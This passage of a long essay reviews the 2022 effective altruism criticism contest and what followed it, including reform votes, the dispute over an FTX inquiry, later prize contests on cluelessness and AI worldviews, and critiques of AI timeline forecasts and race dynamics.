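| Avoid conflicts of interest more strictly, e.g. no reviewing of grant proposals by one's housemates | 62 |
| Engage more with academic fields such as disaster risk reduction | 51 |
| Set up a fund that matches donations in a way that favours projects with many donors | 43 |
| Build one searchable database of all EA grants | 39 |
| Stop managers pressing staff not to publish criticism of core beliefs | 24 |
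| Make no major reforms for six months | 18 |
| Have every organisation name funders who gave it over $100,000 | 16 |

Young also posted a comment for people to vote on as a cutoff, and anything that scored lower shouldn't happen. The comment scored 23, so disclosure of large funders fell below the cutoff, even though a huge undisclosed risk at one funder had just hurt the whole movement. One opponent said disclosure would only help readers shame organisations for taking money from people they disliked.

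The scores are an unreliable measure of opinion. The statement that EA institutions should "select for diversity" in hiring had a net agreement score of −21, while the statement that EA organisations should aim to be less politically and demographically homogenous had +27. A user who noticed this suspected that voters disliked anything that sounded "woke". Another replied that following the first statement would sometimes mean hiring a weaker candidate, whereas the second only states a goal. That seems to explain at least part of the gap.

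As of late 2026, no major EA funder is known to have adopted the most ambitious reform, which was to hand grant decisions to the membership, although the authors' five-year deadline does not expire until early 2028. Since 2023, the EA Forum has held donation elections in which users vote on how to divide a small fund. These resemble the experiments with collective funding that the authors wanted, but there is no clear evidence that their post led to the elections.

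The bigger governance changes were at Effective Ventures, CEA's parent charity. It appointed new chief executives, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX, and later decided to make its projects, including CEA, independent. The FTX crisis explains these changes much better than the contest or *Doing EA Better* does. Effective Ventures had lost a major donor and faced legal claims from that donor's bankruptcy estate, so it would have had to act even if nobody had published a critique.

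### The dispute over an FTX inquiry

Effective Ventures reported that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone there knew of the fraud. This did not settle what people across the movement had heard about Bankman-Fried's conduct, or why they continued to support him. In spring 2024 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked on the forum why EA had never investigated this properly. He wrote that people in EA would happily spend hundreds of hours on criticism contests, but that after the worst disaster in the movement's history "we aren't willing to pay even one investigator to review what happened".

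Bensinger then spoke privately to someone involved in EA's response to the collapse. On 4 April he wrote that leaders were probably less opposed to an inquiry than he had thought. Zach Robinson, CEA's new chief executive, said in the same thread that he wanted to address the concerns but would wait until he could give them proper attention. He had just started six weeks' leave.

A commenter who expected an inquiry to be boring gave the most detailed case against one, arguing that rumours are a bad way to detect fraud and that nobody would trust a bank whose main safeguard was that executives might hear rumours of it. The commenter therefore saw little use in learning exactly how rumours about Bankman-Fried had spread, and thought the effort would be better spent on finding a real safeguard. Another user favoured an inquiry, arguing that EA's leaders still seemed to be relying on rumours and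 that a documented account of how that had failed might persuade them to stop.

The word "rumour" was also disputed. Former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had described serious dishonesty they had seen themselves. One commenter asked whether any leader had believed such reports and decided that backing him was still worth it. This seems the best argument for an inquiry, because it concerns the leaders' judgement and doesn't depend on whether anyone could have detected the fraud.

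Another user, writing anonymously, proposed a review of how EA might have indirectly contributed to the crime. It would cover each stage of EA's involvement, from encouraging Bankman-Fried to earn money in order to give it away, through helping him start Alameda, to launching the Future Fund. For each stage, the reviewers would ask how EA could have contributed, how much it mattered, and what to do differently. The user was most concerned about the Future Fund, because well-publicised philanthropy had made FTX look more trustworthy to investors and customers.

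AnonymousEAForumAccount, who wrote the prize-winning review of CEA, also publicly called for an inquiry in July 2024. No investigation of the scope Bensinger wanted appears to have followed.

### Later contests

Nobody appears to have held another contest for criticism of EA as a whole. GiveWell's contest covered only its own cost-effectiveness analyses, and Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest was about AI. The closest recent example, in August 2026, concerned a single argument.

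That argument comes from Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk. He thinks our evidence about the distant future is so poor that, if we care about everyone impartially, we can't justify preferring one action to another. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition* invited people to attack one of his premises, deny that his conclusion follows, or accept the conclusion and explain what an altruist should do. The ordinary prizes totaled about $7,000, but an exceptional entry could win up to $50,000.

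The panel did not meet the request in *Doing EA Better* for judges with dissenting views. Its three members were DiGiovanni, the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen, and Jesse Clifton, grants director at Macroscopic Ventures, which funded the prizes. Anon324, in *Announcing*, asked whether it was "a little strange" for the author and a co-author to judge criticism of their own work. In 2022 judges had stepped aside when an entry criticised their employer. A similar rule would have kept DiGiovanni from judging most of the entries, though he knew better than anyone whether an entrant had understood him.

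This contest was more closely linked to funding decisions than the 2022 one, because a person who helped direct a funder's grants was reading the entries. The organisers said the arguments could in principle affect Macroscopic's priorities, and that the funder might pay promising entrants to continue their research. But they set no deadline and did not promise that anyone at the funder would respond.

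A commenter who works in philosophy asked if an entry could win by arguing that people should give up impartial altruism, and doubted that a society of logical positivists would have given W.V.O. Quine a prize for the essay that helped end their movement. The organisers said they would welcome such an entry if it engaged with a specific part of DiGiovanni's argument.

Aldred and Tremlett (2026) reported in *Results* that the contest drew 76 essays. The judges gave a first prize and two joint second prizes, but did not award the $50,000 because the essays had not significantly changed their minds, though DiGiovanni said that one essay had moved him towards a particular way of making decisions under cluelessness. Magnus Vinding, who had also won $1,000 in 2022, shared second place. He had entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before and thought blind review was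 fairer. Aldred and Tremlett called this a great point that the organisers had missed when they designed the competition.

### Leech's three years

The 2026 contest also gives some evidence on Leech's claim that deep criticism takes about three years to change people's views, by which time they have forgotten its source. He made that claim more than four years ago.

EA seems willing to argue about its foundations. Aldred described cluelessness as the movement's central intellectual problem, and if DiGiovanni is right, effective altruists can't justify any of their priorities on impartial grounds. But DiGiovanni's argument did not come from the 2022 contest, and philosophers had been writing about cluelessness for many years before it. The collapse of FTX also makes the contest's effect harder to judge, because it gave people in EA a strong reason to change their views whether or not they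 had read any of the entries.

Leech made one prediction that he could check, giving a 10% chance that an entry by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew would eventually change his mind. Pettigrew had argued that the case for preventing extinction looks different if one is averse to risk. Leech does not seem to have said publicly whether the entry changed his mind. His general claim is much harder to test, since readers who have forgotten the source of an idea can't report it. He may well be right about how people change their minds, but the organisers of a contest couldn't use his theory to tell a slow success from a failure.

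## The contest and the dispute over AI-risk priorities

Later events rarely show whether a criticism of EA was right. Criticisms of its focus on AI are a partial exception, because several depended on how fast AI would advance, which is much clearer now than in 2022.

### The case for spreading the money

*Doing EA Better* contains the fullest version of the complaint. It objects to how much of the movement's money and attention went to AI risk, but it does not dismiss the risk, which several of its contributors worked on.

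They started with Open Philanthropy's grants for preventing global catastrophes, which went mostly to AI and engineered pandemics, with AI well ahead. They thought this neglected much of the field, such as work on making societies less vulnerable to disasters of any kind. John Halstead replied that the amount spent on AI, pandemics and farm animals was "pitiful", and that environmentalism gets far more resources than EA ever has. If a funder looks for gaps that others have left, its spending will look lopsided, which isn't a fault if the gaps are real.

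Whether they are real depends partly on forecasts, which the authors distrusted. EA tends to rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The authors thought these were often impossible to estimate for existential risks, and that the answers depended on how the problem was framed. They cited a 2020 review in which Beard, Rowe and Fox found flaws in every method of quantifying existential risk and judged the most popular methods the least rigorous.

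They also accused EA of a double standard about experts. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell warns that AI could threaten humanity, they said, people in EA point out that he wrote the book on AI, but ignore earth scientists of similar standing who say the same about the climate. Halstead answered that his view of climate change agreed with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and with climate economists. The authors replied that economic models break down in the extreme cases at issue, and that he demanded a level of confidence about climate risk that nobody demanded about AI.

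The criticism of the double standard has merit, but weak forecasts are not evidence that a risk is small, because an estimate based on little evidence can be too low as easily as too high. Anyone who moves money from AI risk to volcanic risk is also relying on a forecast, even if it is unstated.

The authors then argued that the focus on AI suits both the movement's donors and its members. AI is the threat that most interests donors who made their fortunes in computing, and wealth offers little protection against extinction, unlike most other dangers. As for the members, the authors noted that the movement's estimates had led it to pay "analytic philosophers and computer scientists like us" to work on problems from their favourite science fiction.

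Halstead didn't think the interests of technology billionaires explained much. He wrote that EA had persuaded two of them and that a third had believed in EA before he was rich, while the vast majority gave their money to other things or kept it. He also couldn't see how slowing down AI would benefit technology founders. The authors conceded that they had paid too little attention to culture, and suggested that EA had absorbed its tastes from the San Francisco Bay Area's technology industry.

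Some donors had a more direct financial interest in AI. FTX invested about $500 million in the AI company Anthropic in 2022, and Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, had invested in it the year before. Such investments give a donor a reason to believe that AI will be powerful, but not to believe that its development should slow down.

The authors said that a belief can suit the people who hold it and still be true. The belief's convenience is a reason to have people without the same interests check the arguments, but it isn't evidence of what they will find.

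The authors therefore concluded that funders should aim for robustness instead of optimality. An optimal allocation has the highest expected value if the funder's information and assumptions are correct, while a robust one stays close to the best available even if they are wrong. The authors argued that even people who agreed with the current priorities should want funding spread more widely, and they suggested rejecting the bad proposals and then choosing some grants by lottery.

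Robustness can reduce the good a funder expects to do, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a funder has $100 million and thinks there is a 50% chance that worries about AI are justified. If they are, each million spent on AI does 10 units of good; otherwise it does none. Each million spent on other risks always does 1 unit. Putting everything into AI gives an expected 500 units but a 50% chance of achieving nothing. Splitting the money equally gives either 550 or 50, an average of 300, so the funder gives up 200 expected units to guarantee at least 50.

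The likely reply is that nobody knows the 50% or the 10% figure. The main disagreement is over whether these numbers mean anything. If they do, spreading the money is expensive insurance, at least until the best AI projects run out. If they don't, the funder has no good reason to think that concentrating it is better.

### Two contests about AI

The two largest funders in EA both knew that their AI grants depended on uncertain judgements, and both offered prizes for challenging those judgements. The Future Fund offered its prizes first, on 23 September 2022, a week before the results of the criticism contest. The fund thought it was "really possible" that its work on AI was "a misguided sideshow", that it should focus on AI even more, or that it was working on the wrong parts of the problem. It also wanted to find out whether large prizes were a good way to buy knowledge.

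The fund published its probabilities and offered money to anyone who could shift them far enough. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly as AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Fund's probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, losing control of it causes extinction or drastically limits humanity's future | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
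| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | not offered |

The probabilities came from Nick Beckstead, who ran the fund. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for analyses that became the standard reference or critique on one of these questions, and at least six smaller prizes of $15,000 or $50,000.

The fund accepted that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. A panel of superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) would therefore look for entries the fund had wrongly passed over, and could have extra prizes awarded to them. The 2022 criticism contest had no comparable outside check.

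FTX went bankrupt seven weeks after the announcement and six weeks before the deadline. The AI Alignment Forum's *Future Fund Worldview Prize* page still lists essays by Katja Grace, Steven Byrnes, and Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, including Grace's widely read "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case".

Open Philanthropy took over the idea ten days after FTX's bankruptcy. Schukraft (2022), in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, made work posted after 23 September eligible, so people who had already written something for the Future Fund could enter it. The contest opened in March 2023 with $225,000 for six winners. Entrants were to write about when AGI would arrive and the risk of catastrophe if it did. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, called it the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's competition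 and acknowledged that the prizes were much smaller.

There were 135 submissions. According to Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the prizes went to:

- Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow, $50,000, for arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years
- Quintin Pope, $50,000, for arguing that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun its good behaviour
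- David Wheaton, $37,500, for putting the chance that AI becomes deceptive by default below 1%
- Zach Freitas-Groff, $37,500, for estimating the risk of an AI takeover from comparable past events
- Michael Cohen, $25,000, for arguing that AI trained to imitate people is probably safe
- Alex Bates, $25,000, for an analysis of how uncertainty about the inputs affects forecasts of AI risk

Bates had won the largest award in the 2022 contest for applying a similar method to GiveWell. Unlike the Future Fund's prizes, the AI Worldviews Contest prizes had a solvent funder, and Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* (2023) records that the full $225,000 was awarded in August 2023.

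Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and specialists estimated existential risks and tried to persuade each other. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, while the median AI specialist put it at 3%.

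Some readers concluded from the list of winners that Open Philanthropy had become less worried about AI, and one was upset that this seemed to be happening just as the problem became urgent. The Open Philanthropy employee answering questions under the results said that staff held a range of views, and that even the judges should not be seen as "collectively moving our views a ton". The contest had asked for the best challenges to those views, so the winners were naturally more sceptical.

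This is a disappointing result for a contest meant to find considerations that could change the funder's mind, but it is hard to interpret. Perhaps the judges had already considered most of the arguments or were too attached to their views. Six essays may also be too little to outweigh years of work. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Open Philanthropy did not publish its judges' probabilities before and after reading. One commenter complained that nobody knew which arguments the judges had found useful or rejected, and expected all the effort to go to waste.

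The Future Fund's design was better for showing whether criticism had changed the funder's views. The fund had stated its probabilities in advance and tied the largest prizes to changes in them, so awarding a large prize would have been public evidence of such a change, and awarding none would have been informative too. FTX collapsed before anyone could find out whether the design worked.

### Jennifer Lin and the Biological Anchors report

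In *A review of the bio anchors report*, Lin (2022) criticised the calculation that many people in EA relied on to predict when transformative AI would arrive. Ajeya Cotra had used several biological quantities, or "anchors", to estimate how many computing operations it would take to train such a system, and then estimated when somebody could afford that many.

One anchor is the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, this suggests a requirement of about 10^27 operations. Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10^28, and she gave it only 5% of the weight in her forecast. The evolution anchor, at the other extreme, is an estimate of all the computation in animal nervous systems since they first evolved, about 10^41 operations. It served as a rough upper bound because developers could repeat what evolution had done if no method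 using less computation worked.

Lin made two main arguments. She saw no firm grounds for expecting the AI architectures of 2022 to reach general intelligence just by getting bigger. She also denied that the evolution anchor was a safe upper bound, because nobody knew how to specify a set of possible designs that was small enough to search and contained a generally intelligent one. Searching a set without such a design would fail however much computing power was available.

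A reader replied that everything depended on whether the brain contains some "special sauce" missing from current algorithms. The reader thought this at most 5% likely, and said Lin seemed to put it at about 50% and Cotra at 10%. Lin agreed with this description, but argued that Cotra's calculation couldn't settle the question, so anyone who began with a high estimate could reasonably keep it.

Her doubts about existing architectures have held up poorly. When FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, came out in November 2024, the leading models solved under 2% of it. The next month OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for its o3 model. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, the best models have now mostly outgrown the research group METR's benchmark for how long a task AI can complete. As far as outsiders know, the leading models are still based on the transformer, an architecture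 from 2017.

The early part of this progress also took far less computation than Cotra's anchors. Public estimates put the training of the leading models of 2023 and 2024 below 10^26 operations, which is less than a hundredth of Cotra's median for the brain's lifetime and less than a quadrillionth of the evolution anchor. Cotra's figures assumed the algorithms of 2020, and Cotra expected better ones to reduce the requirement, so the comparison is not quite fair. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to better algorithms.

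This gives Lin a partial defence. Developers enlarged the models of 2022 and also trained them to work through problems in long chains of intermediate steps, releasing the first of these "reasoning models" in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. If the systems of 2022 lacked some special ingredient, developers found much of it within two and a half years.

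Her argument about evolution still seems right. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists it as a reason to raise the estimate by an unknown amount, alongside other objections that would raise it as high as 10^60 or discard the anchors. But an upper bound matters only if the routes that need less compute fail, and they didn't. The Biological Anchors report now looks too cautious. Cotra's median date was originally around 2050, but in 2022 she moved it up to about 2040.

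One of the contest's judges wrote that Lin's review had made them less convinced by the evolution anchor as a basis for expecting transformative AI by 2100. The review therefore succeeded by the contest's main criterion, which was changing minds. But anyone who moved their forecasts to later dates because of it moved them in the wrong direction, which the judges couldn't have known at the time.

### Haydn Belfield and the race

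Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, focused more on how people would behave as AGI approached than on when it would arrive. He described two American weapons programmes. Scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German atomic bomb, but Germany decided against a crash programme in June 1942. In the late 1950s, analysts at the RAND Corporation believed the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961, new intelligence showed the Soviet Union had four, while the United States had about forty.

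Belfield expected something similar with AI in the next few decades. Well-meaning researchers would come to believe that a dangerous rival, most likely China, had more than a 10% chance of building AGI first. They would support a "sprint", which he illustrated with a budget of 0.4% of American GDP, or about $84 billion a year. If the rival was not racing, they would have sped up a dangerous technology for nothing. He advised them to check that the race was real, to be suspicious of secrecy and to remember that no sprint could succeed without scientists.

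Readers objected that Belfield had chosen cases to fit his conclusion, since the United States had also underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Another reader thought he was judging with hindsight, because it had been reasonable to fear a Nazi bomb. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, and said he was offering a cautionary tale, not a claim about how often such mistakes happen. He was more struck that neither programme stopped when better information came. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign from the Manhattan Project after learning that there was no German bomb to deter.

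Much of what Belfield described happened within a few years. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had resigned from the Future Fund along with Beckstead, argued that the United States had to stay ahead of China in developing superintelligence. That November a congressional commission recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Private companies have provided most of the money. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $300 billion on capital projects in 2025, largely for AI, several times the size of Belfield's sprint.

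The leading laboratories justify their pace in similar terms. In 2025 OpenAI told the White House that America's lead over China was narrow and shrinking. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic described its strategy as a "calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others.

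However, the central mistake in Belfield's two stories, imagining a rival who wasn't there, doesn't fit the present situation well, because the laboratories can see each other's models and Chinese companies publish some of theirs. Anthropic's bet depends on whether powerful AI would be coming just as fast if the most safety-minded developers had stayed out. That is harder to judge, since a company that joins a race because it seems inevitable makes the race more likely.

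*AI as a Trojan horse race* adds that even a real race may not be worth winning. It compares AI companies to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. Other cities' haste is no reason for a city to want the biggest horse. Belfield's advice to check whether the rival is racing does not address this danger, because the horse could hold soldiers either way.

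### Timelines, danger and money

Progress since 2022 has largely settled the argument about timelines against those who thought powerful AI was a distant or fanciful concern. That weakens one part of the case in *Doing EA Better*. The forecasts were as uncertain as the paper said, but the main error was to expect too little progress. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, which counts against the Future Fund's choice of superforecasters as neutral judges. The market-based essay that won $50,000 in 2023 also looks weaker, since it treated investors' calm as evidence that transformative AI was not close.

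Fast progress in AI does not settle how dangerous AI is. The Future Fund's table listed the chance of AGI separately from the chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives. Multiplying its figures of 20% and 15% gives an overall risk of 3%. Raising the chance of AGI to 90% increases that risk to 13.5%, without any new evidence about whether people can control AGI. This is only a rough calculation because the dates in the two claims differ. Someone who accepted Wheaton's or Cohen's arguments could believe that AGI was imminent and still put the risk very low. Fast progress might make catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives by leaving less time for safety research, but that needs a separate argument.

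It also doesn't show that EA's funders have divided their money well. AI risk is more urgent if advanced AI is closer, but it is also less neglected now that governments and large companies spend money on it, so the next million dollars might do more good elsewhere. Nor does it answer the complaint about who decides where the money goes, because a few donors and grantmakers can be right about the speed of AI and still have financial or personal reasons to prefer some responses to it over others.
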